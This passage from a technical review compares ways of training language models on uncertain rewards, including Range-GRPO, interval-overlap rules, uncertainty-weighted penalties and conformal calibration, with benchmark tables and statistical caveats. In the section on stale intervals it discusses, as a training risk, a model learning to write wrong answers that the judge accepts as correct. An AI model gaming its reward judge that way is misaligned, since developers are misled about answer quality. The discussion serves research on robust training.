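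For the main experiment, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 mathematics questions with known answers and 1,024 questions from other subjects without them. A judge rated each unlabelled answer on five points, such as whether it could verify the result and how many of the other answers agreed. A small model turned the ratings into a predicted reward, and conformal calibration added the interval. The average scores were:

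| Method | Six mathematics tests | Three other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Range-GRPO, λ = 1 | 42.7 | 56.6 |
| TraPO, the strongest baseline | 40.6 | 52.9 |
| UARM | 39.1 | 50.0 |

Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Changing one setting in TraPO, a method that selects which unlabelled questions to trust, moved its two averages by 2.6 and 1.2 points. The 2.1-point lead in mathematics is smaller than the first shift. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also warns about small gains. In its tests on a one-billion-parameter model, Dr.GRPO beat GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, a lead no larger than the difference between the runs.

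The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the pairwise weights, because it doesn't compare them with training on the midpoints of the same intervals. The judge and the calibration may therefore account for the gain. The UARM run used a different reward model and a learning rate one third as high.

One group from the training logs shows how the weights work. Seven of its eight answers were correct. Six of them had the interval [0.71, 1.00], the seventh had [0.48, 1.00], and the wrong answer had [0.00, 0.12]. The seventh answer's midpoint was just below the group's mean, so using midpoints gave it negative credit. Range-GRPO made its credit positive, but only about +0.003, compared with +0.093 for each of the other correct answers. The non-overlap rule would give all seven +1/8 and the wrong answer −7/8, the same credits that Dr.GRPO would assign if the correct answers were known. Lee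 and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often intervals separate right answers from wrong ones this cleanly.

### Weighting the penalty

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) multiplies the penalty for moving away from the starting model by the variance of each answer's reward, so an answer with a more uncertain reward needs a higher reward for the model to favour it. The paper uses PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO was developed.

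In most of the experiments, a judge rated each text's aesthetic value with an interval from a to b on a scale of 1 to 100, and gave a wider interval if people were likely to disagree. These intervals describe disagreement between people, unlike conformal intervals, which describe the judge's errors. The algorithm drew the reward at random from the interval and used (b − a)²/12 as the reward's variance.

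Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 models with each method for seven combinations of language model and reward source. The average reward did not differ significantly in any combination, but the variance between runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower with the weighted penalty. The chance of ending up worse than the starting model also fell, from 36 to 7 per cent in one combination and from 48 to 41 per cent in another. Where a judge supplied the intervals, the evaluation used their midpoint as the true reward, so it couldn't detect errors in the judge's ratings.

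A stronger penalty for every answer could also make the runs more alike. An interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33, so its penalty in the published formula is 33 times the usual one. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) avoids this ambiguity in one experiment by using the same penalty for every method. The experiment trains on one of 20 reward estimates at a time and calculates the variance from the other 19.

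None of these methods checks whether two intervals overlap. *IRPM* (2026) comes closer, but it trains the judge itself. It scores a preferred and a rejected answer several times each, computes a confidence interval for each average score, and uses the ends of the intervals as thresholds for rewarding the judge. It presents the intervals as a practical heuristic without a strict coverage guarantee.

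### The cost of ignoring overlapping pairs

Under the non-overlap rule, every answer gets zero credit when all the intervals in a group overlap, so the model learns nothing from the rewards. It may still change, however. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that the penalty for moving away from a reference model remains active when all the credits are zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes how DAPO, another variant of GRPO, leaves such groups out. With the non-overlap rule, this would concentrate training on the prompts where the judge can tell the answers apart.

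Ignoring uncertain pairs also discards useful evidence. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models a judge's errors as independent and normally distributed with the same standard deviation. Suppose that one answer is better than another by exactly that standard deviation. For 100 such pairs, the expected results are:

| Rule | Pairs decided | Correct among those decided |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the scores | 100 | 76% |
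| Separate 50 per cent intervals | 45 | 89% |
| Separate 90 per cent intervals | 5 | 98% |

Comparing the scores gives 52 more right answers than wrong ones, while the 90 per cent intervals give only about 5 more. Random errors tend to cancel out over many updates, so the model would learn faster from the raw scores. But if the errors are systematic, such as the preference for hedging in the clustering experiments, they don't cancel out, and it is safer to ignore pairs whose intervals overlap, provided that the calibration data includes the error and the intervals are wide enough to reflect it.

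With this rule, the model may also stop learning too early. In the toy task, neighbouring words differ by 0.1 in reward, and the average interval in the Range-GRPO runs was 0.36 wide. If every interval had that width and was centred on the true reward, any two of the four best words would overlap. A model that produced only those four would get no further credit, even if it always chose the fourth-best. Range-GRPO would continue to favour the better words because it still counts overlapping pairs.

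### Intervals that go stale

Conformal intervals depend on the calibration answers being exchangeable with new ones, but training changes the answers the model writes. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes methods that reweight the calibration data to correct for such changes, and notes that the weights are hard to calculate for data with many dimensions. Range-GRPO simplifies the calculation by reducing each answer to the judge's five ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1. If a combination of ratings becomes twice as common as it was among the calibration answers, the errors recorded for it count twice as much.

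This correction assumes that answers with the same ratings remain equally likely to be correct. If the language model learns to write wrong answers that the judge accepts as correct, that assumption fails, and reweighting old errors can't reveal the failure. The intervals may then be narrow and not overlap, yet be in the wrong order. This would be especially harmful under the non-overlap rule, which uses only the pairs it counts as decided. Coverage in the toy task stayed at about 93 per cent, above the target of 90, but the predictions in that task were based on fixed facts about the words, such as their frequency, so there was no judge whose mistakes the model could exploit.

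New labels can detect the problem. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) periodically recalibrates using new answers from the current model to questions with known correct answers. It uses the results to decide how many answers to generate for each prompt, but the same procedure could update reward intervals. This is harder for poems or advice, because people would have to rate new answers throughout training.

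### Training on the lower end

A developer worried about overrated answers can use the lower end of each interval as the reward. This keeps every strict preference in the interval order, since L(x) > U(y) implies L(x) > L(y). But it also ranks pairs that the interval order leaves undecided, because each answer now has a single score.

In the example with three answers, the lower ends are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.40, which give credits of −0.10, +0.10 and 0. Answer 1 now ranks last, although its true reward is well above that of answer 3. The non-overlap rule gives answer 1 zero credit, so training on that group would neither encourage nor discourage it. Using lower ends penalises answers for being hard to judge. This protects against padded answers with inflated scores, but it also discourages good but unfamiliar answers.

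Training on the lower ends of the intervals is more cautious than training on midpoints only if the intervals differ in width. If they all have the same width, every lower end is the same distance below its midpoint. That distance cancels when GRPO or Dr.GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so training on lower ends gives the same credits as training on midpoints.
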